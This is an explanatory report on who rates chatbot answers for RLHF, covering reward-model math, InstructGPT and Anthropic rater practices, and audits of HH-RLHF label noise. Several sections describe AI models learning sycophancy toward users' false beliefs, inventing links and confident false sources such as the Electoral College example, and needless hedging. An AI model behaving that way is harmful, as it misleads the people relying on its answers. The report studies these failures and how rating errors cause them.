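# Who rates AI answers: the quality and expertise of the workers behind preference data

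## How raters' choices train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two or more answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and picks the best one. This choice is called a preference rating. Raters are also called labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or AI trainers. Those who rate answers for the best-known chatbots are paid, and are usually recruited by a company working on the AI developer's behalf. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

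A chatbot trained this way learns to give the kinds of answers its raters preferred, including those they preferred by mistake. A rater who can't tell whether a medical answer is true still has to choose, and the training data records that choice in the same way as a doctor's. The model's accuracy and values therefore depend partly on who the raters are, what they know and how much time they have to look things up.

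### What a rater sees and does

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes screenshots of the interface that raters used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The first screen shows a user's instruction beside one of the model's answers. The rater gives the answer a mark from 1 to 7 and answers a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the answer fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. The screen also has a Skip button and a running clock. After marking every answer, the rater sees them together on a second screen and ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties where two answers seemed about equally good. In the screenshots, the rater is ranking short summaries of a news article about research on parrots.

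InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt. This collects comparisons efficiently, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Many other projects show just two answers and ask how strongly the rater prefers one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Eight-point ratings are reduced to a win or loss before training, so strong and slight preferences are treated the same in training. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is often incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

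### From a choice to a chatbot

Nobody could rate every answer a chatbot will ever give, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model is a language model with a modified final layer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952:

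P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B. rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 point higher, and 88% if it is 2 points higher.

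Suppose the rater has put parrot summary A above summary B, but a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. Under the formula, those scores give A only a 43% chance of winning. The training algorithm computes a penalty of 0.85, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, which raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores reach 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, A's predicted chance of winning rises to 57% and the penalty falls to 0.55. The adjustment is smaller when the model already gave the rater's choice a high probability.

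Next, the chatbot writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to read these answers. For InstructGPT, raters had ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and this last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgment and can give bad answers high scores. The rater's judgment of the parrot summaries therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through a small shift in the reward model's scores that also affects answers on subjects the rater never saw.

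### Random and systematic error

Inverting the formula gives the lead the reward model will learn from raters' choices. If A wins a share p of the ratings, its learned lead is ln(p/(1−p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A correct answer that wins 80% of its ratings against a wrong one gets a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

If 20% of the ratings flip at random, because raters are tired or click the wrong box, the correct answer keeps four fifths of its wins (64% of all ratings) and gains a fifth of its losses (4%), so it wins 68%. Its lead falls to 0.75, which is a weaker signal but still puts the correct answer ahead.

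*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness in much the same way, by assuming that the rater gives up and tosses a coin on some share of the ratings. A flip rate of 20% corresponds to coin tosses on 40% of the ratings, since half of all tosses land on the right answer anyway. In this model, the ratings still preserve the order of the answers unless every rating is a coin toss, but the more tosses there are, the more ratings it takes to see that order. The paper cites several studies that put noise above 20% in many preference datasets, as well as experiments on summarising and dialogue in which noisier ratings produced worse models. Random error wastes money and lowers quality, but more ratings can make up for much of it.

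Unlike random errors, systematic errors favor one kind of answer. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a fluent, wrong one. Those who can check the facts choose the correct answer 95% of the time, while the others judge by how the answers read and choose it 35% of the time. If one rater in five can check, the correct answer wins 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 35% = 47% of the ratings. Its lead is ln(0.47/0.53) = −0.12, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

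| Share of raters who can check | Correct answer wins | Its learned lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

Below the break-even point of 25%, buying more ratings from the same pool makes the correct answer less likely to win a majority. If raters choose the correct answer 47% of the time, it has roughly a one in four chance of winning a majority of 100 ratings by luck, and practically no chance with 10,000.

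These numbers are invented, but there is a proof of the mechanism. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as whether the rater could check the facts. They proved that a standard reward model, even with unlimited data, ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives on average across all raters. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it gives no extra weight to a minority of raters who knew the answer.

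The same pooling applies to needs and values. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers have no use for information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students, so they give it low ratings without making any factual mistake. The chatbot then stops offering the information to the students who depend on it.

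Even a lead as small as −0.12 can have a large effect in the final stage of training, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows with a simplified model of that stage. In the model, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot starts out giving the correct and the wrong answer equally often, it gives the wrong one 53% of the time with β at 1, the same rate as the raters, and 77% of the time with β at 10. With β still at 10, the randomly noisy ratings, which have a lead of 0.75, yield the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Hard optimisation therefore amplifies systematic rating errors, even though it reduces the effect of random ones.

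Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They took factual questions, added a false belief on the user's part, and generated 64 answers that went along with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Then they scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the false belief rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicted. The experiment shows that reward models can favour agreement with a false belief, but not which habits of which raters cause this. The researchers suggest that raters may favour answers that sound supportive or may share the user's misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*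 (2026) applies similar reasoning to bias caused by shifts in the raters' own state. Experiments in which raters preferred wrong answers are described later in this report.

### Agreement and accuracy

Developers rarely know the right answer to every comparison, so they often report the agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. This rate can be converted into an estimate of accuracy under the strong assumption that raters make mistakes independently. If each of two raters is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1−a)². Setting that equal to 0.73 gives a = 0.84.

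The equation has a second solution, 0.16. Two raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree exactly as often as two who are right 84% of the time, so we can't distinguish the pairs by their agreement rate alone.

A less extreme case is more worrying in practice. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons contain something misleading that makes every rater choose the wrong answer. To reach the same 73% agreement overall, the raters need to agree on only 66% of the rest, which independent raters would do if each were right about 79% of the time. Their accuracy over the whole set would then be 63%, well below 84%.

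Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. Two competent people can want different things from a poem or a piece of advice, and Liu and colleagues stress that preference data usually has no "true label" to check against, which makes individual raters hard to audit. An expert could rate a sample of the same comparisons, but on three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal auditor would need to inspect about 100 to 500 ratings per rater to tell careful from careless work with reasonable confidence, because so many of the pairs were close calls. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and counting how often the two verdicts match. This is cheaper and catches raters who choose at random, but it would miss a rater who consistently prefers a fluent wrong answer.

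Usually only one person rates each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a single contractor for most comparisons to save money. The percentages in the examples above are therefore best read as shares across many similar pairs in a dataset, not as a panel's votes on one pair.

### From developer to rater

A typical rating involves a developer, a vendor and a rater. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, decides what it wants rated and what counts as good. The vendor, such as Scale AI or Appen, finds and manages the raters. Lambert, who has built RLHF teams, says the developer and vendor sign a contract and agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of priorities and corner cases. The ratings then arrive in weekly batches. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, the early batches serve mainly to calibrate the work, and the developer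 expects to discard a larger share of them.

Developers collect ratings on a tight schedule because they can't stockpile them years ahead. Ratings are most useful when they compare answers from the current model or a closely related one. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, developers have to book raters weeks in advance.

Information gets lost along this chain. The developer sees raters' choices but not how much effort went into them. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the relationship as a textbook problem of contract design, in which the company wants careful work, careful work takes effort, and the company can base pay only on what it can measure. InstructGPT's contractors also could not see the situation in which a user had asked a question, so they had to guess from the text alone what the user wanted.

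According to Lambert, no openly released model as of 2026 has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and vendors' standard contracts often forbid publishing the data. Much of what the public knows about raters therefore comes from a few unusually detailed papers, from journalists and from the workers themselves.

### Other kinds of data work

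Some ratings go into the reward model and change how the chatbot behaves, while others only measure its behavior. To measure it, raters compare a new model's answers with an older model's, and the result is reported as a win rate. Ouyang and colleagues used ratings for both purposes, taking the test prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. If raters mistake fluent errors for good answers, the win rate will overstate the quality of a model that makes such errors, which may lead the developer to release it. When the same sort of rater supplies both kinds of rating, the test will tend to miss the faults that training introduced.

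Raters also do work that doesn't involve comparing answers. They write prompts, as well as example answers for the chatbot to imitate in an earlier stage of training. Some label passages of text as violent, sexual or hateful, typically so that a developer can train a filter to detect such material. This labelling helps determine what a system blocks rather than the style or accuracy of its answers. Press coverage often conflates these jobs.

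### Preference ratings in 2026

Human preference ratings are now one of several sources of training signal. Another is AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of a human rater. Lambert estimates that a human preference rating costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement by a strong AI model costs less than one cent. Developers also have AI models grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for the particular prompt. In mathematics and programming, they can often do without human or AI judgement because a program can check the final answer or run the code. Lambert sees the main innovation in this automatically checked training and the reasoning models it produces.

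Developers still use ratings for what no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and the handling of delicate requests. The exact mix of human and AI judgements in the leading models is not public, but Lambert reports that the companies still regard good human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI preference data is the reverse. His description of human data fits raters who know the subject and make occasional mistakes, but when four raters in five can't check the answer, as in the example above, human data is biased as well.

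## OpenAI's forty contractors for InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI published one of the fullest descriptions any AI company has given of its raters. It explained how it recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, what it tested them on, and what backgrounds some of them had. Many of its methods came from a project on summaries two years earlier.

### The summarisation project of 2020

OpenAI had already trained models in 2019 on people's choices between summaries. The raters thought the models' summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap by managing the raters much more closely.

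OpenAI's researchers hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New raters first did paid training on a shared set of summaries of Reddit posts. For some pairs of summaries, they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on, and were paid by the hour rather than per comparison. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater on a video call, and fired the weakest performers.

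Before reading the post, each rater wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you've read the post. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The screen showed everything needed to check a summary, and the raters seem to have used it. On news articles, they preferred an article's first three sentences to a human-written summary. This surprised the researchers, so they reviewed a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of these, the rater had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Ten of the 20 human summaries contained information that wasn't in the article, and 13 left out a key point.

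On the summaries that the researchers had rated most often, raters agreed with a researcher 77% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, though this rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the whole training set.

They also tested whether several raters do better than one. On pairs with enough ratings, a vote among three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, agreement would have risen to 81% (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, which more votes can't fix. The project still collected only one rating for most pairs, to cover more pairs. Leaving out the raters who agreed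 least with the others didn't improve the reward model.

In a voluntary survey of 21 raters, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Stiennon and colleagues warned that their approach might not work for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They thought researchers' own choices were probably the wrong gold standard for those tasks, and that developers should hire raters from the groups the model affects.

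### Hiring and screening for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was such a task. Its raters judged answers to almost anything that OpenAI's customers had typed in, from story ideas to questions about code. OpenAI again hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and again used its researchers' judgement as the standard. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four parts:

1. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that were sensitive, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers had flagged the same texts and measured how often they agreed.
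2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote their own answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that covered many groups between them.

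The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The researchers made the final selection subjectively, from anonymised results.

The test therefore favored people who noticed harmful content and judged answers much as OpenAI's researchers did. No part of it measured knowledge of any subject, such as medicine, law or programming, or skill at looking things up. The ranking exercise may have revealed some ignorance, but only when a candidate preferred an answer that the researchers recognized as false.

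This emphasis only partly fits the prompts. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content. About 12% of the customers' prompts were open questions, which come without a source text. Ouyang and colleagues' examples include how to take the derivative of the sine function and who the indigenous people of New Zealand are. Raters had to know such facts or look them up, whereas raters of summaries could check facts against the original post.

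OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This relies on raters recognizing what they don't know, so it fails when a wrong answer looks plausible enough that they see nothing to check. Instead of skipping, some raters used a translation service to judge answers to simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

### Instructions and their side effects

The contractors went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small to make it easier to communicate with people who were doing the work full-time. The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project as they spotted confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure.

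OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because, it explained, it really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. So when a training rating favoured the less truthful of two answers, the rater may have missed the error or may have seen it and followed the instructions, and the reward model learns the same thing either way.

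Instructions can also cause systematic errors, even when raters follow them carefully. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility (honesty about what one doesn't know). Raters may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

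### Who the contractors were

Nineteen contractors, a little under half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities about 5% each |
| Age | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35 and over: 26% |
| Highest education | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37%, doctorate 0% |

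With so few respondents, 22% is about four people. The group was young and well educated, but the published results don't include the respondents' fields of study or previous occupations.

The same 19 people answered questions about the job. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed, though about a third found the work repetitive. All of them were glad to have done it. People who dislike a job may be less likely to answer their employer's survey, so these results probably overstate somewhat how much the contractors liked the work.

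Ouyang and colleagues don't state the contractors' wage. A 2023 NBC News report, excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT is Powered by $15-an-Hour Contractors*, gives a figure of $15 an hour. The News, a Pakistani newspaper that also covered the story, describes this as the starting rate and adds that the contractors received no benefits. The figure may not hold for contractors in Manila or Dhaka, or for the period when the contractors rated InstructGPT's answers. The NBC report profiles Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old AI trainer in Kansas City who had previously made fast-food sandwiches, worked as a custodian and done sound for live theatre. Ouyang and colleagues thank a rater of the same name in their acknowledgements, so he very probably worked on InstructGPT.

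Six of the names in the acknowledgements also appear in the summarisation paper's, so part of the team had probably compared model outputs before working on InstructGPT.

### Agreement with other raters

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors but did not screen them or use their ratings for training. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

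Oddly, the unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, and Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the unscreened raters saw easier comparisons. Under the formula from the previous section, they would be right 87% of the time, against 84% for the screened raters. But agreement rates are a poor measure of skill when the comparisons may differ in difficulty, so this gap doesn't show that screening made raters worse.

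OpenAI used the held-out raters to test whether a model trained on 40 people's choices would please anyone else. The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the training raters did.

A second experiment tested the reward model in the same way. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on, which is about how often two raters agree with each other. For raters they had not trained on, the figure was 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing (19.6 points out of 22.4) when predicting the choices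 of new raters. They had therefore learned mostly what the raters had in common.

Raters can share mistakes. If most raters in every group prefer a fluent wrong answer because they can't check it, a reward model trained on four groups will still predict the fifth group's choices well. All five groups had passed the same screening test and asked the same researchers about difficult cases. To find out whether the raters were right, OpenAI would have needed answers checked by someone who knew the subject, and neither experiment used any.

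Ouyang and colleagues usually collected only one rating per comparison. They concede that repeated ratings could have shown where contractors disagreed, but they don't assume that the majority's preference should settle those disagreements. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to whom they had aligned the model with. They say the model learned preferences that a particular set of contractors formed while doing a paid job under OpenAI's instructions, and they reject "human values" as a description of those preferences.

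The model also learned the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because they supplied most of the prompts. A customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps users on its site as long as possible. The customers also weren't typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

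The InstructGPT paper doesn't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. It suggests training models that can adapt to the values of different groups, but acknowledges that someone would still have to decide which groups count. Later projects, such as PRISM, collected much broader data on raters' backgrounds and values.

### What developers have disclosed since

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the technical reports and model documentation of five developers for information about how they chose and trained their raters. The table gives the main results.

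| Developer | Fullest account of its raters | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022): hiring, screening, team size, survey | No further information, up to GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | A 2022 paper on US-based crowdworkers, whom it vetted more lightly | A short statement about working with data platforms |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023): tests of reading, writing and understanding of guidelines, but no headcount or demographics | No details of hiring or screening for Llama 3 and 4 |
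| Google | Gemini 1 (2023): a general statement about diversity and good practice in some data work | No details of hiring or screening |
| Alibaba | None | None |

Even Meta's account is incomplete, because it describes tests only for the people who wrote example answers, and Chalkidis could not establish whether the raters took them too. Among InstructGPT's raters, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which Chalkidis misreports as the share based in Southeast Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters may well account for part of the 53%.

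Developers published less about their raters as their datasets grew. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, whereas Meta collected around 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Chalkidis suggests that developers say less because they now concentrate on reasoning and other new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and train increasingly on model-generated data. He doesn't rule out commercial secrecy.

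Companies have become less open in other respects as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points over the same period, and Meta's by 29. In the first edition, in 2023, all the companies assessed were opaque about data labor. Some of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labor to create training data.

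Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has one paragraph on crowd workers in more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic confirms that people hired through data work platforms still select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. The company commits to working with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and maintain safe workplaces. It doesn't name the platforms or give the workers' number, pay, countries or qualifications.

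## Anthropic's crowdworkers and the answers they did not check

In April 2022, a month after OpenAI described InstructGPT, Anthropic described a similar project in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI had hired raters whose choices matched those of its researchers, whereas Anthropic looked for people who wrote good conversations and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic also released the ratings, so outsiders have been able to look for mistakes in them.

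### The task and the workers

Workers chatted with a language model about any task that could be done in text, such as answering a factual question, editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn the model gave two answers. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that answer. In a separate task, called red teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful answer. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the answer they picked. Anthropic threw out the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

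Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's since-closed marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic invited US-based workers with "master" status, a qualification for people with a good record on the site. It had also tried the general and international pool, where the data seemed considerably worse in spot-checks, though it made no systematic comparison. At the time of vetting, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations, kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and banned a few whose work was very poor. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similarly light way. This gave them around 30 "select" workers, half from each site. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mainly did red teaming.

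Anthropic tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage. It paid the Upwork freelancers by the hour and the Mechanical Turk workers by the task. Among the select workers, those from Mechanical Turk accounted for 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because they earned more per hour by finishing conversations quickly. This also gave them a financial reason not to check answers, since stopping to look up a date lowered their hourly earnings.

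Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 20 had a college or graduate degree. The survey results don't include fields of study, and nobody tested the workers' knowledge of any subject. Bai and colleagues assumed that most of them knew little about programming, and the data contains few conversations about code. The workers' nationality probably affected the model. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it answered with US law and opinion polls, which the researchers attributed to training in English by Americans.

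### Why Anthropic did not screen the choices

The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of answers. They could easily assess writing by reading a sample, but checking someone's choices meant redoing them. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for money as a smaller dataset that they had checked more thoroughly. They saw no need to settle what a helpful answer was, because they wanted to find out whether the training method worked.

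Anthropic did try some of the usual quality controls. A company can normally mix in control questions with known answers, but here every worker was having a different conversation, so Anthropic had workers review one another's choices instead. Workers who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to tell apart, even though the researchers valued those conversations most. The researchers then tried grading workers on how well they reviewed, but these grades agreed poorly with the researchers' own impressions of who held good conversations. That is some evidence against their guess that good writers are good judges, although the grades may have been unreliable.

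*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts how OpenAI and Anthropic used their raters. OpenAI used raters to extend its researchers' judgement to cases the researchers had no time for, so a rater who disagreed with the researchers was wrong by definition. Anthropic treated its workers' choices as independent evidence about which answers were good, but Coyne points out that it weakened this independence by discussing hard cases with the select workers in a Slack channel.

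The bet on the crowd had another weakness: with about 20 people producing most of the data, it was a small crowd.

### Agreement with the researchers

The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples and agreed with them about 63% of the time. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, where agreement was mostly between 72% and 77%. With so few examples, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

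If researchers and workers were equally good and made mistakes independently, the formula from the first section implies that 63% agreement means each group was right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were instead right 90% of the time, the workers were right only 66%. The 75% and 66% figures are inferred from the agreement rate, not measured against checked facts.

The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. One would expect this if many of the workers' mistakes were random, since random mistakes largely average out in training.

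### Broken links

Anthropic did ask for honesty. Its basic message to workers was that "lying isn't helpful". In a page of longer instructions, it told them to fact-check specific claims and be very suspicious of any web link, and warned that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics. One example was a bad answer about introducing a new dog to a cat, which claimed that 70% of owners with several pets had trouble and that feeding the animals side by side always solved it. Anthropic explained that the advice was wrong and the statistic invented. In a later message, it encouraged the select workers to ask nonsense questions, such as why it's important to put machine screws in pasta, and to reward the model for contradicting them.

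Even so, the researchers didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues gave no figure, but they remarked that a dead link is probably one of the easiest lies to expose. Checking a link takes one click and no knowledge of the subject, so if workers often skipped it, they probably also missed many wrong dates, doses and quotations, which take longer to check.

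A link makes an answer look researched, whether or not the link works. If most workers judge answers by how they look, the reward model learns from their ratings that links are good, and the chatbot can then get a higher score by inventing one. Because this error is systematic, more ratings from the same people would not have fixed it.

### The election example

The researchers tested their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic staff had written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model picked the right answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that Google researchers had reported for people. It was confidently wrong on three examples, each of which paired an admission of ignorance with a thorough, sophisticated and misleading answer.

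In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologizes for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have found the information on a government website and explains the Electoral College in three neat paragraphs. It correctly says that the winner takes all the electors in 48 states. But it says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. It also leaves out the electors that each state gets for its two senators. The reward model scored this answer much higher than the first.

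A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to prefer confident explanations with invented sources to "I don't know".

The example doesn't prove that the workers taught the reward model this preference, because they never rated it. Bai and colleagues cautioned that a person had written the false answer, while the reward model had learned only from answers written by language models, so it may have scored the example wrongly because it was unlike its training data. Before it was trained on the workers' ratings, the reward model had also trained on comparisons from websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, and it may have learned to prefer long, confident answers there. Researchers need controlled experiments with planted errors to find out what raters themselves choose in such cases.

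The researchers found a similar problem in the finished chatbot's writing. When asked where the word "gaol" comes from, it gave a fluent history with slightly wrong Old French and Latin forms. A professional writer hired for comparison got them right. The researchers thought most readers would need a reference work to notice the errors. They concluded that once a model's errors are subtle enough, human raters stop penalizing them properly.

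### Gains in truthfulness

Even so, training on the workers' ratings made large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, the only truthfulness benchmark Anthropic reported. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and in the version Anthropic used, the model picks the true answer from a list. Larger models improved more. The researchers presumed that their instructions about honesty were part of the reason.

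These gains are compatible with the broken links. An educated American can often recognize a popular myth from memory but has to click a link to find out that it's dead. Ratings by such people could therefore discourage myths while encouraging invented sources, and TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format would detect only the improvement on myths.

Even on TruthfulQA, Bai and colleagues saw plenty of room for improvement. They expected other methods to work better than human feedback for making models honest, since many sources of truth don't depend on anyone's judgement. They mentioned projects in which models looked things up and backed their answers with evidence.

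### Audits of the released dataset

The released ratings, known as HH-RLHF, cover about 161,000 pairs of answers for training and 8,600 for testing. One answer in each pair is labeled "chosen". In the red-teaming pairs, workers picked the more harmful answer, and the other one is labeled "chosen".

Several teams have estimated how many of these labels are wrong, mostly by using AI models as judges. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset and looked for pairs in which the rejected answer got the higher average score. Liu, Yi and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair four times. Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about a random sample, as a baseline for a method of finding suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for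 LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Audit | Judge | Labels found wrong or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models | About 25% of training pairs |
| Liu, Yi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 27% of training pairs reversed; another 5% vague, toxic, identical or empty |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% of sampled training pairs, 18% of sampled test pairs |
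| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Cleanlab | 39% of entries flagged as potentially wrong |

The estimates differ so much because the judges had different instructions. Anthropic asked its workers to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness, while GPT-4 was told to value both equally. In some of the 27%, therefore, the worker and GPT-4 may both have followed their instructions. AI judges also disagree with one another. When Song and colleagues searched the test set for errors, Gemini confirmed 191. At least one of two other AI models agreed on 118 of these, and both agreed on only 38.

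Still, many of the labels seem to be mistakes. In one pair, someone had asked how to study for a test, and the "chosen" answer was "That's a tough one" while the rejected answer gave sensible advice. Wang and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how much higher their ten reward models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. A new reward model trained only on the bottom fifth did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing those labels improved it. The next fifth was about as useful as random labels. GPT-4's choices matched only 16% of the labels at the bottom of the ranking, but 96% of those at the top. *RLTHF* (2025) similarly reports that reversing the 25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores produced a better chatbot.

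Some of the apparent noise comes from pairs whose answers were hard to tell apart. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be more alike than those in other datasets. For Anthropic's last batch of helpfulness ratings, workers compared answers from its most improved models, which often gave two decent answers. GPT-4 reversed 42% of the labels in the test pairs from that batch, compared with 23% in those from the first. Anthropic's own reward model correctly predicted 67% of the workers' choices in the last batch, compared with 74% in the first.

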